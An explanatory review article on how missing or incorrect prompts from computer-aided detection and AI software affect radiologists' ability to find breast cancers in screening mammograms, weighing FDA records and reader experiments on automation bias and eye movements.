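# Missed cancers when computer-aided detection fails to prompt in screening mammography

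## How screening mammograms are read and what a computer prompt does

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks areas of a medical image that may contain disease. In breast screening, it marks mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Each mark, called a prompt, is meant to draw a radiologist's attention to a spot they might otherwise miss. Companies began selling these systems in the late 1990s. Deep-learning products, which their makers usually call AI, are now replacing them.

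No computer-aided detection system marks every cancer on a mammogram. Experiments going back to the early 2000s suggest that when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, it can cause readers to miss a tumour they would have found without it. How much harm this does across a whole screening programme is harder to determine, and depends largely on how people read mammograms and what the software shows them.

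### The examination and the decision

A screening examination normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, with one taken from above and one at a slant from the side. The person who examines them is usually called a "reader" because, in some countries, trained radiographers and breast clinicians do this job alongside radiologists. The reader decides only whether to recall the woman for further tests (more X-rays, ultrasound, perhaps a biopsy) or leave her until her next routine screen, and does not diagnose cancer at this stage.

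Few women who attend screening have breast cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) used 10,096 examinations from the 1996 round at two British screening centres. The original readers had found 85 cancers, or about one in every 119 women. Another 49 cancers appeared over the following three years, before the next screen was due. Cancers that appear between a negative screen and the next one are called interval cancers.

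Some interval cancers involve no reading mistake, because the tumour grew quickly or did not show on X-ray. But Gilbert and colleagues cite reviews of the earlier films that found signs of an abnormality in 16% to 27% of interval cancers. The reader may have overlooked these signs or judged them harmless. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers American screening detected, another 20 went unfound until later. Readers had overlooked about half of those 20, and the other half had looked benign.

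Computer-aided detection (CAD) addresses the half of missed cancers that readers overlook, because a prompt can draw a reader's attention to an area they skipped. If the reader has already examined the area and judged it to be a cyst, the manufacturers of early systems did not intend the prompt to change that judgment.

### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002), a review of a CAD system called Second Look, reported that double reading, in which two people interpret each examination, increased sensitivity by 5% to 15% but was "not commonly performed". Double reading is the norm in much of Europe, where disagreements go to arbitration, either by discussion or by a third reader.

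The rules for recalling women vary between centres. At one of the two British centres in Gilbert's study, a woman was recalled for tests if either reader wanted it, without arbitration. The other centre used a five-point scale. A score of three or more from either reader meant recall, and a one from both meant no recall. If the higher score was two, the readers discussed the case with each other or with another colleague. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes reading in the British programme as essentially collaborative, with the final decision often coming out of a group discussion.

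The harm a missing prompt can do depends partly on how many people read the mammogram. With single reading, a cancer the reader misses goes undetected until it causes symptoms or the next screen. With double reading, a second reader may find it, but this is less likely if both readers use the same software, because the tumour is unmarked for both of them.

CAD offered American clinics a substitute for a second reader. The first system had a list price of $179,500, according to *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine that the system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

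### From image to prompt

The FDA summary of Second Look describes in detail how this older system worked. A laser scanner first turned the film into a digital image. The software then ran two searches, because early breast cancer tends to appear as either a cluster of tiny calcium specks (microcalcifications) or a denser patch of tissue (a mass).

To find the specks, the software used a filter to bring out small bright spots, then separated them from the background by comparing each with the brightness around it. It kept the spots with shapes usually associated with malignancy and grouped them into clusters of more than three, each within 3 millimetres of another. It then measured the specks' spread and brightness. To find masses, it used a coarser version of the image and a filter that favoured roundish bright regions, then compared their size and shape with reference values.

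At this stage the output was a list of candidate regions, most of them not cancer. Each had measurements that correlated with its estimated likelihood of being malignant. A final stage compared each candidate with all the others from the same woman's images and kept only the set most likely to contain a cancer. The software marked these on a printout, using rectangles for calcifications and ellipses for masses. The reader could not tell how close an unmarked candidate had come to being marked.

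With a lower threshold, the software marks more cancers but also more healthy tissue, so someone has to choose where to set it. Gilbert and colleagues used the ImageChecker, the main competitor to Second Look, with thresholds that gave a sensitivity of about 85% for masses and 98% for calcifications. At those thresholds, it made an average of 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per woman.

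At that rate, the software would place about 2,500 false marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women. Perhaps eight of those women have a cancer that a reader could detect. Even if the software marked every one of these cancers, in one view or both, it would place only 8 to 16 true marks. iCAD (2023), in its manual for a later SecondLook system, warns users that 99.6% of all marks fall on normal tissue or benign findings, which is close to this estimate. A reader who works with CAD therefore dismisses most of its marks.

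Some versions of the ImageChecker also give the reader a rough indication of the score by drawing larger marks for findings the algorithm ranked higher.

### What deep learning changed

The ImageChecker already used neural networks in 1998, running on a Pentium II computer. Newer systems differ in what the network analyzes. In the older systems, engineers decided in advance how bright and round a candidate had to be, or how many specks it had to contain and how close together. A cancer that didn't meet these criteria never reached the later stages of analysis. A deep-learning system learns its own features from the pixels by training on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes.

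The output has changed as well. MammoScreen 4, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, marks findings and attaches a level-of-suspicion score to each one, to each breast and to the examination as a whole, according to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces. It can also take a woman's earlier examinations into account. The ImageChecker could not do that: Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* warns that the device "is not designed to detect changes from other mammograms". (Hologic bought R2 Technology, the company that made the ImageChecker.)

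A score for the whole examination lets the software act as a reader itself or sort examinations by risk, which the old systems could not do. But a system that shows marks still needs a cut-off, and a cancer that scores below it reaches the reader unmarked.

### When the software misses a cancer

Alberdi and colleagues named two ways the software can miss a cancer. A cancer is "unmarked" if the software places no prompts anywhere on the mammogram, and "incorrectly marked" if it places prompts but none of them are on the tumour. Incorrect prompts at least bring the reader back to the images, though to the wrong part of them, while an unmarked cancer leaves the reader with no prompts to check.

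Neither kind is rare if we count cancers diagnosed later. Gilbert and colleagues had full data on 312 women with cancer. The software had marked the right place on the 1996 films in 119 of them, only other places in 85, and nothing in 108. Most of these women were diagnosed after 1996, some of them years later, and many of their tumours may have been invisible at the time.

Sensitivity and specificity, the usual measures of accuracy, mean slightly different things for readers and for software. A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, while the software's is the share in which a prompt lands on the cancer. A reader's specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, while the software's is the share of normal cases with no prompts at all. CAD's specificity is low by this measure. Of 861 normal cases in Gilbert's sample, the software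 left only 36% without prompts, whereas readers using it correctly chose not to recall 95%.

The software's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are in the test. Second Look marked 85% of cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 63% of a set that readers had earlier missed. Readers' measured sensitivity can include tumours they didn't identify, because the usual scoring counts any recall of a woman with cancer as a hit. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reviewed 5,839 written reports on cancer cases from a British trial and found that in about 13.5% of recalls the reader had picked out something other than the tumour.

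The terms for the mistakes readers make with computer prompts come from aviation. Psychologists who studied pilots in a flight simulator during the 1990s divided the mistakes people make with automated aids into two kinds. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning, and a commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. In screening, a reader makes an omission error by failing to recall a woman because the software left her cancer unmarked, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to give an aid's output more weight than it deserves.

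A reader who misses an unmarked cancer might have missed it even with unaided reading, since tumours that are hard for software to detect tend to be hard for people too. In Gilbert's study, readers recalled 97 of the 119 women whose cancer had a prompt on it (82%) and 8 of the 108 with no prompts (7%). This gap is weak evidence that missing prompts caused readers to miss cancers, because the first group contains nearly all the cancers that readers had already found without help in 1996. Gilbert and colleagues noted that readers had recalled 29 cancers that lacked a correctly placed prompt, and took this as a sign that missing prompts had not misled anyone. But readers can find 29 such cancers and still miss others that they would have caught unaided. Determining whether missing prompts mislead readers requires knowing how they do on the same cancers without the software.

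### When the reader sees the prompts

The reader can examine the images and form an opinion unaided, then switch on the prompts and recheck the places they mark. In concurrent reading, which MammoScreen 4 uses, the marks appear alongside the images from the start. The software can also show information only on request, such as the score for a suspicious spot the reader selects.

In the first arrangement, the software cannot cause the reader to miss a cancer if the reader does the first look exactly as if the software did not exist and never withdraws a recall afterwards. The marks can then only add recalls. Concurrent reading offers no such guarantee, because the reader never forms an unaided opinion. When marks are shown on request, whether the software can cause a miss depends on what the reader does when it shows no mark.

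### The 1998 approval

American regulators chose the first arrangement. R2 Technology, a Californian company that set out to market research from the University of Chicago, applied for approval of its M1000 ImageChecker in December 1997 and received it on 26 June 1998. According to the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the device is meant to mark regions of interest for the radiologist to look at after the initial reading, to minimise "observational oversights". A few days later, the FDA explained to the public that the radiologist first reads the mammograms in the conventional way, then activates the ImageChecker and looks at the highlighted areas on a monitor. The radiologist then re-examines those areas on the original film for anything missed that needs following up.

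In their chapter, Alberdi and colleagues quote a warning from the 1998 labelling that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" (ordering further tests) if the device failed to mark the site. Hologic's later manual repeats this warning next to a list of the device's known weaknesses: it is less sensitive to masses than to calcifications, does worse in dense breasts and is not designed to detect skin thickening or a retracted nipple. iCAD goes further and tells radiologists that neither the presence nor the absence of a mark should influence their diagnosis in any way.

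According to the instructions for Second Look, the radiologist did not need to re-evaluate the mammogram if the printout showed no marks. This is reasonable because the radiologist has already finished the first reading, but it also means that a printout with no marks is the signal to move on to the next woman.

Hologic's manual compares the ImageChecker to a spellchecker. The comparison is also relevant to cancers the software fails to prompt. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues cites research on spelling and grammar checkers, which found that errors the checker failed to flag harmed skilled writers more than less skilled ones.

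The evidence behind the approvals could not show such losses. For the ImageChecker, the FDA reported that detection improved from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers, based on the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. The Second Look file shows how one such benefit was calculated. Researchers collected 177 cancers that had been visible on earlier mammograms but that readers had missed, ran the software on them and found that it marked 62.7%. They scaled this down to allow for prompts that a radiologist would dismiss, but did not subtract any cancers lost, and estimated that the software would prevent about 80 of at most 306 misses, a reduction of 26.2%.

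In a second study of Second Look, ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms, first without the software's marks and then with them. They wanted further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 677 after. Because both readings took place in the same sitting, comparing them cannot show whether the radiologists were less careful on the first reading because they knew the marks were coming. A rough check against older records suggests they were not, since the same radiologists' rate of further tests was 13.3% in the months before the study and 16.6% on the first reading during it. But they may have taken extra care because they knew researchers were watching, and the study did not report how many cancers they missed on the first reading.

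Even so, the FDA concluded that Second Look did not increase the potential for missed lesions when radiologists used it "as labeled". Taken literally, this is close to true by definition, for the reason given above. Neither study of Second Look addressed whether radiologists could use it as labelled day after day.

CAD spread quickly regardless. By April 2002 R2 had shipped more than 400 systems, which according to the company had analysed the mammograms of over three million women worldwide (AuntMinnie, *R2 passes three-million mark*, 2002). Over the next decade CAD became routine in American mammography, although large evaluations of its results were disappointing.

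In 2018 the FDA proposed moving CAD for mammograms and several other kinds of image into a lighter regulatory class (Federal Register, 2018), and the change took effect in 2020. The FDA listed misuse of the device by "not following the appropriate reading protocol" as one of the risks to health, because it could lower sensitivity. To reduce this risk, it proposed labelling that describes the intended protocol and the training for it. Manufacturers do not have to check whether trained radiologists finish reading before they turn the marks on.

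## Experiments in which the software left cancers unmarked

To test whether the lack of a prompt makes readers miss a cancer, researchers need tumours that the software misses and people can find. Ordinary screening yields very few. In the roughly 10,000 examinations that Gilbert and colleagues studied, the software left unmarked only five of the cancers that the original readers had found. At that rate, collecting twenty such tumours would take about 40,000 examinations.

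Researchers therefore build enriched test sets, with far more cancers than a clinic would see and often far more software errors. Readers go through the set with and without the software. Because both conditions use the same tumours, the comparison isn't biased by the tendency of cancers the software misses to be hard for people too. But readers who know the set is full of cancers may not read the way they do at work, which complicates nearly every result below.

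### Twenty readers with prompts, nineteen without

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) reported the effect, which they had found by accident. Most of the team studied software reliability at City University in London, and they treated the reader and the CAD software as two components of one system. For their model, they needed to estimate how often the reader fails when the software has failed. A British trial of the ImageChecker had produced only about 16 CAD misses, too few for this estimate, so they ran another session with more.

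The manufacturer supplied 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had correctly marked 10 of the 30 cancers, put prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and put no prompts on the other 9.

Readers might have changed how they used the software if they had noticed it was doing worse than usual, so the researchers kept the size of the set, the number of correctly marked cancers and the share of normal cases with false prompts close to what the same readers had seen in the trial. Some readers seem not to have noticed. Ten of the twenty filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed its usual share of cancers, and five thought its prompts were more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

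The twenty participants were twelve radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician. They were told to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the software. But the prompts were already on the paper printouts where they recorded their findings, so they could have looked at the prompts first.

The readers using the software recalled 52% of the women with cancer, and the least successful reader recalled 27%. In the trial, readers using the same software had averaged 76%. Either the missing prompts had misled the readers or these cancers were unusually hard to find. To find out which, the team gave the same films to 19 other readers, who worked without any software and recalled 68%.

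The table shows the share of women each group recalled, for both cancers and normal cases. The last column gives the odds of recall with CAD divided by the odds without it, calculated from those shares.

| Cases | Number | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Cancer, incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% | 0.6 |
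| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% | 0.3 |
| Normal, with prompts | 12 | 8% | 13% | 0.6 |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 6% | 12% | 0.5 |

On average, readers without CAD recalled about 20 of the 30 cancers, and readers with CAD recalled about 16. The nine unmarked cancers account for roughly half of that difference. For seven of the nine, at least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD did not recall the woman. The difference was also statistically significant for incorrectly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones.

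Some of the tumours may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group reviewed the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six probably did not show on the films. Four of the six were unmarked cancers. When the researchers excluded these six, readers recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without. For incorrectly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences were still significant, but the result for unmarked cancers was now based on five tumours.

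Some of the senior readers could not see two of the tumours even with a magnifying glass. None of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either woman, whereas six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. If a tumour doesn't show on the film, a reader who recalls the woman is probably reacting to something else, but the scoring still counts the recall as a detected cancer. So part of the unaided group's higher sensitivity may have come from recalling more women rather than seeing more cancers.

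The table is consistent with this, because readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including healthy women and women whose tumour had a prompt right on it. This pattern is hard to interpret because the researchers did not allocate readers at random. They recruited the unaided group only after seeing the results with CAD, and said they would have preferred random allocation. Judging by qualifications, the readers with CAD should have been at least as good, since they included twelve radiologists and the unaided group included six. But if they happened to be stricter about whom they recalled, they would have missed more of these cancers with or without CAD.

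The odds in the last column offer a rough check. The odds of recall are the number of women recalled divided by the number not recalled. For correctly marked cancers, they were 81 to 19 with CAD and 90 to 10 without, a ratio of about 0.5. Odds are more useful than percentages here because they allow for the fact that a slightly stricter reader still recalls nearly all the obvious tumours but misses many of the doubtful ones. For unmarked cancers, the ratio is 0.3, the lowest in the table. Without the probably invisible tumours, it rises to 0.4, close to the ratio for correctly marked cancers.

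Each row has so few tumours that chance could easily change any of these ratios. Missing prompts may have had a strong effect, but it is also possible that the readers with CAD were less inclined to recall anyone, and that missing prompts explain only some of the gap.

### The same radiologists, six months apart

Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read the same mammograms twice, once with the software and once without, and published the results in the American Journal of Roentgenology in 2006. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, they selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening mammograms from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 114 came from women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 from women whose cancer appeared within a year, and 113 from women diagnosed in the following year. The two reading sessions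 were six months apart.

On average, CAD made no difference to how many cancers the radiologists found. Without it, they identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year, compared with 62% with it. They were slightly better with CAD at correctly identifying women who had no cancer.

The average combined different results for marked and unmarked tumours. When the software had marked the cancer, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. When the software had left a visible lesion unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. Cancers diagnosed in the second year showed a similar pattern, and in both groups the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked lesions.

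A fall of 7.3 percentage points means that the radiologists, when using CAD, missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they could find on their own. This is a much smaller drop than the one in London, but it is better evidence because the same people read in both sessions, so the difference cannot come from one group being stricter than the other. If something unrelated to the prompts had made all of them more reluctant to recall women in the CAD session, they should also have missed more of the marked cancers, and they did not.

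The readers may have become more reluctant to recall cases, with the prompts on marked tumours making up for it. But if using CAD caused that reluctance, the software still indirectly made them miss the unmarked cancers.

Correct prompts also helped very little in Taplin's figures. The gain on marked cancers was only 0.4 points, and it came with a loss on unmarked ones. "It is hard to ignore the technology," Taplin said, and he thought the results raised the question of whether CAD could do harm.

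### Making the prompts worse

The harm from a missing prompt, if any, might depend on what else the software has marked. Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) tested this on a single reader in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*. They displayed 120 mammograms, containing 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, in five ways. One version had no prompts, and the other four had prompts on either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image.

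The reader had to ignore every prompted region and search only the rest of the image for abnormalities. Nobody reads mammograms this way in practice, but the task isolates how prompts affect the search of unprompted regions. Without prompts, the reader found 76% of the abnormalities. With prompts, the reader found 43% to 60% of the unprompted abnormalities.

Distraction may not explain all of that drop. Prompts that mark 90% of 95 abnormalities leave only about ten unmarked. If those ten were the least conspicuous, readers would have found a smaller share of them even without prompts.

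Raising the number of false prompts from 0.5 to 2 per image significantly reduced detection in the unprompted areas. The lower rate is realistic for older systems, since the ImageChecker in Gilbert's study made 2.5 false marks per woman, or about 0.6 per image. The drop in detection is harder to attribute to the unmarked tumours themselves, because adding false prompts does not by itself change which tumours lack one. A reader's ability to find an unmarked tumour therefore seems to depend partly on the number of false marks elsewhere in the image, and a system that makes fewer of them might do less damage when it misses a cancer. Poller and colleagues warned that with a poor system, losses in the unprompted areas could cancel out the gains in the prompted ones.

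One person's results are weak evidence for any of this, particularly when that person read the same mammograms in five versions. Zheng and David Gur, who both worked on the experiment, also studied prompts of varying quality in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004). Other researchers have tested volunteers without medical training. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, the participants learned to look for a handful of example masses.

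### Advice that was wrong on purpose

An AI that rates the whole examination can also mislead a reader by suggesting the wrong rating. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes a study of this by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard American scale for breast imaging findings, while seeing ratings attributed to a fictitious AI system. The suggested ratings were all correct in the first 10 cases, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

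Radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, though there were only five in the last group.

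These numbers are often the most dramatic in discussions of automation bias, but they are weaker evidence about missed cancers than they seem. They compare ratings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. Some of the 80% accuracy with correct suggestions presumably came from the suggestions. If the radiologists would have been 65% accurate alone, for instance, 15 points of the drop would reflect the benefit of correct suggestions, and only the rest would be harm from incorrect ones.

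A rating that is too low could lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer, while one that is too high could lead to unnecessary tests. The accuracy figures combine both kinds of error. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) compares the experience groups by direction of error only for ratings that were too high. Inexperienced readers had a mean bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. These scores are evidence about commission errors and don't establish that experience protects a reader when the software misses something.

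Even a rating that is too low differs somewhat from a missing prompt. A radiologist who sees "benign" on the screen has to disagree with an explicit assessment to recall the woman, whereas an unmarked tumour comes with no assessment.

Dratsch's radiologists could see the AI's opinion when they gave their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists deliberately wrong AI advice either before or after an initial reading, to see whether forming an opinion first would help. When the AI's recommendation came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after an initial reading, they abandoned a correct first impression for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

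The instructions for early CAD systems required radiologists to read the mammogram before seeing the software's marks, but this is a weak safeguard if radiologists then give up correct answers this often. However, the radiologists in Pesapane's study were responding to an explicit recommendation, which is probably harder to resist than the absence of a mark.

### Ten British readers and a commercial AI

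*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the London experiment, and it used a real product and real misses. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with software from Lunit, a South Korean company. An eye tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds. The software scored each suspicious region from 0 to 100 and displayed a prompt on those scoring 10 or more.

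The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and placed false prompts on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader recalled five or six of these women instead of 10. The full paper appeared in Radiology in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. Even with only ten readers, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which readers took part.

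Unaided, these readers were good at finding the cancers that the AI missed. The equivalent unaided detection rate was 46% in London and 37% for Taplin's radiologists. The readers therefore complemented the AI on these 14 cancers, and their detection rate could fall a long way if they deferred to it. The rate would have less room to fall on cancers that the AI missed and people also find difficult.

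Readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI's false prompts than without them, and median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%. This is odd, because if readers follow the AI, false prompts should lead them to recall more healthy women. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI showed three prompts, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI.

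One explanation is that the scores reassured the readers. A reader could take a prompt marked 35 out of 100 as a reason to look closer or as a sign that there is probably nothing there. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of what AI flags. But scepticism about the prompts would only bring readers back to the level they reached alone, so it doesn't explain why they did better.

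Another explanation is that readers recalled fewer women of every kind in the second round. All ten read without AI first and with AI second, so the effect of the software can't be separated from anything else that changed between the rounds. Readers may have found the first round strange, recalled almost every case, and become more selective by the second. The median specificity without AI was 21%, which means the typical reader wanted to recall 11 of 14 healthy women. In Gilbert's study, where cancers were about as rare as in the readers' usual work, readers recalled 7% of the normal cases that had false prompts.

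On the normal cases with false prompts, the odds of recall fell from about 3.8 to about 1.6, a factor of 2.4. If the odds on the 14 missed cancers had fallen by the same factor, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 50%, but it dropped to 39%. By this estimate, a general drop in recalls could account for two thirds of the fall, and the missing prompts for the remaining 11 points. A drop from 50% to 39% is a loss of about a fifth, which is also the proportion Taplin's radiologists lost.

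That estimate is weak evidence because it uses medians from ten readers on 14 cases of each kind. It could also understate the software's harm. If the low scores on false prompts reassured readers, then the AI also caused the fall in recalls on normal cases, and there may have been no general drop to subtract.

Results for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly could help to show whether readers were simply recalling less in the second round. If they were, they should have recalled fewer of these cancers too, unless the prompts offset the decline. The meeting abstract does not report sensitivity for these cancers. A better design would have had half the readers start with the AI, so that any change between rounds affected both conditions equally.

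Readers' memory of the cases probably doesn't explain the fall. A reader who recognised a suspicious mammogram after six weeks would be more likely to recall the woman for further tests the second time, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

### Could the eye movements explain it?

Taib and colleagues recorded where readers looked to find out whether the AI changed how they searched. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. In one group of cases, the average length of a fixation also fell from 0.56 seconds to 0.54.

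Reports disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie links them to the cancers that the AI missed. The abstract links them to normal cases with false prompts, as does a passage from the paper, quoted by Hall, in which Taib and colleagues describe "a quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. The authors' own words should settle the disagreement, so readers had shorter fixations on the cases where their decisions improved. This makes it hard to treat shorter fixations as a sign of careless reading.

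According to Hall, the authors think readers searched less and paused less because the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed lesions. But the change in fixation rate, between 0.47 and 0.44 fixations per second, is small to explain a fall in sensitivity of nearly half. AuntMinnie reports median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Over a reading of that length, the difference in rate comes to about one fixation.

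The fixation rates are also strangely low. People looking at a picture usually make around three fixations a second, so a rate below half a fixation a second must count only some of them, perhaps the longer ones or those on certain parts of the image. We can't tell from a 6% fall in such a count how much of the breast went unexamined.

Missing one fixation could in principle be enough to miss a cancer, if that fixation would have landed on the tumour, but an average over the whole examination can't show whether this happened. That requires knowing whether, and for how long, readers looked at the cancer in the readings where they missed it. Never looking at the tumour is a different mistake from looking at it and deciding it was harmless, but both could produce the same overall rate.

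The lower rate could also be a result of the changed decision rather than its cause. Readers who find something suspicious tend to go back to it, compare it with the other view and mark it, which adds fixations. If the missing prompt made them less willing to recall the woman, they would have had less reason to do these things.

The changes in gaze appeared only when the AI was wrong, and correct output did not alter fixation behaviour. This gives the authors some support, because if readers had simply been quicker or more bored in the second round, their eye movements should have changed on all kinds of cases. But the support is weaker than it appears, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another doesn't mean that the groups differ. The most important comparison for missing prompts is between cancers the AI missed and healthy breasts it correctly left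 unmarked, and this comparison is very weak because only six normal cases had no prompts.

### Test sets full of missed cancers

Alberdi and colleagues anticipated the objection that no clinic sees so many cancers. They answered that both groups of readers saw the same films, so the high proportion of cancers was unlikely to explain why one group did worse. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address the possibility that a test with so many cancers makes unaided readers unusually alert, and that the software removes some of this extra alertness, which readers would never have had at work.

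*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a Swedish experiment in which radiologists read a set of examinations strongly enriched with cancers, with and without AI. Without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. With AI, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and the mean time per examination dropped from 21 seconds to 13. The AI seems to have moved the radiologists part of the way back towards ordinary screening behaviour. If so, some of the sensitivity that readers lose with AI in these tests was produced by the test conditions.

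The overall effect measured in an experiment also depends on how many of the cancers the software marks and how many it misses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking experiment, radiologists read 75 mammograms with cancer and 75 without, and on average they told the two apart better with AI than alone. This is consistent with Taib's result, because readers can gain on the cancers that the AI marks and lose on the ones it misses. Taib's set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, can't show whether this software helps or harms a screening programme.

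These tests also differ from a clinic in how likely an unprompted case is to be cancer. In the London set, 27 cases had no prompts, and 9 of them were cancers. In Gilbert's sample, about 36% of normal examinations had no prompts, or roughly 3,600 of the 10,000 or so in the study. At most five of the cancers that the original readers had found could also have had no prompts, so a woman without prompts had at most about a one in 700 chance of having such a cancer. A reader who relaxes a little when the software marks nothing is nearly always right to do so in a clinic, but would have been wrong to do so for a third of the unprompted cases in the London set.

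The experiments exaggerate how often the software leaves cancers unmarked, but the harm to each woman whose cancer goes unmarked could be just as great in a clinic, or greater, because readers there have better reason to trust the software. The London readers had got to know the ImageChecker in a trial where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Taib's readers had little experience of working with AI, which the authors list as a limitation along with the use of a single product. With months of daily use, readers might learn where the software is weak, but they might also come to think that looking for cancers it has missed is a waste of time.

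Training could shift the results in either direction. Gilbert's readers practised for two months before the study, on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get used to dismissing prompts when cancer is rare. They also wrote down any abnormality they had noticed before they called up the prompts. We cannot tell from either measure how they would have done unaided, but both are closer to proper use of the software than a single session with an unfamiliar product.

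Two editorials accompanied Taib's paper. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worried that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that works well might not notice if it got worse after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. She advised each institution to test its system regularly on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted researchers to evaluate the reader and the AI together, in different kinds of clinic and as radiologists gain experience with the tools.

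Taib and colleagues suggested that manufacturers set the software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts, but without increasing the number of prompts, because more prompts meant longer reading times. These two aims conflict for any given algorithm, because catching more cancers means showing more prompts. Extra false prompts also made Poller's reader worse at finding what the prompts had left out. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but readers might be more likely to miss the ones that remained.

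## How prompts change where readers look

A reader may miss an unmarked cancer because they never looked at it, or because they looked at it and decided it was harmless. Prompts draw the eyes to particular spots, and a reader has limited time for each mammogram, so tissue far from any prompt may get less attention than in an unaided reading. Persuading readers to search the whole breast would recover only the cancers they never looked at.

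### What an eye tracker can tell

The usual eye tracker is a small camera in front of the screen with infrared lights beside it. The system calculates where on the screen the reader is looking from the lights' reflections off the reader's eyes (RSNA, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 2025).

The eyes take in detail during fixations, the pauses between jumps. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends on a region, such as a tumour and a small margin around it. Coverage is the share of the image that lies within a certain distance of a fixation.

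Researchers have to choose that distance because people can notice things slightly away from the centre of gaze, and how far away depends on what they are looking for. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe one experiment on chest X-rays in which a radius of 3.5 degrees of visual angle worked best for finding lung nodules, and another in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the gaze. A researcher who assumes 3.5 degrees counts nearly twice as much area per fixation as one who assumes 2.5. Wu and Wolfe therefore distrust claims about what percentage of an image someone examined. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as a finding that readers covered less of the same images with software than without.

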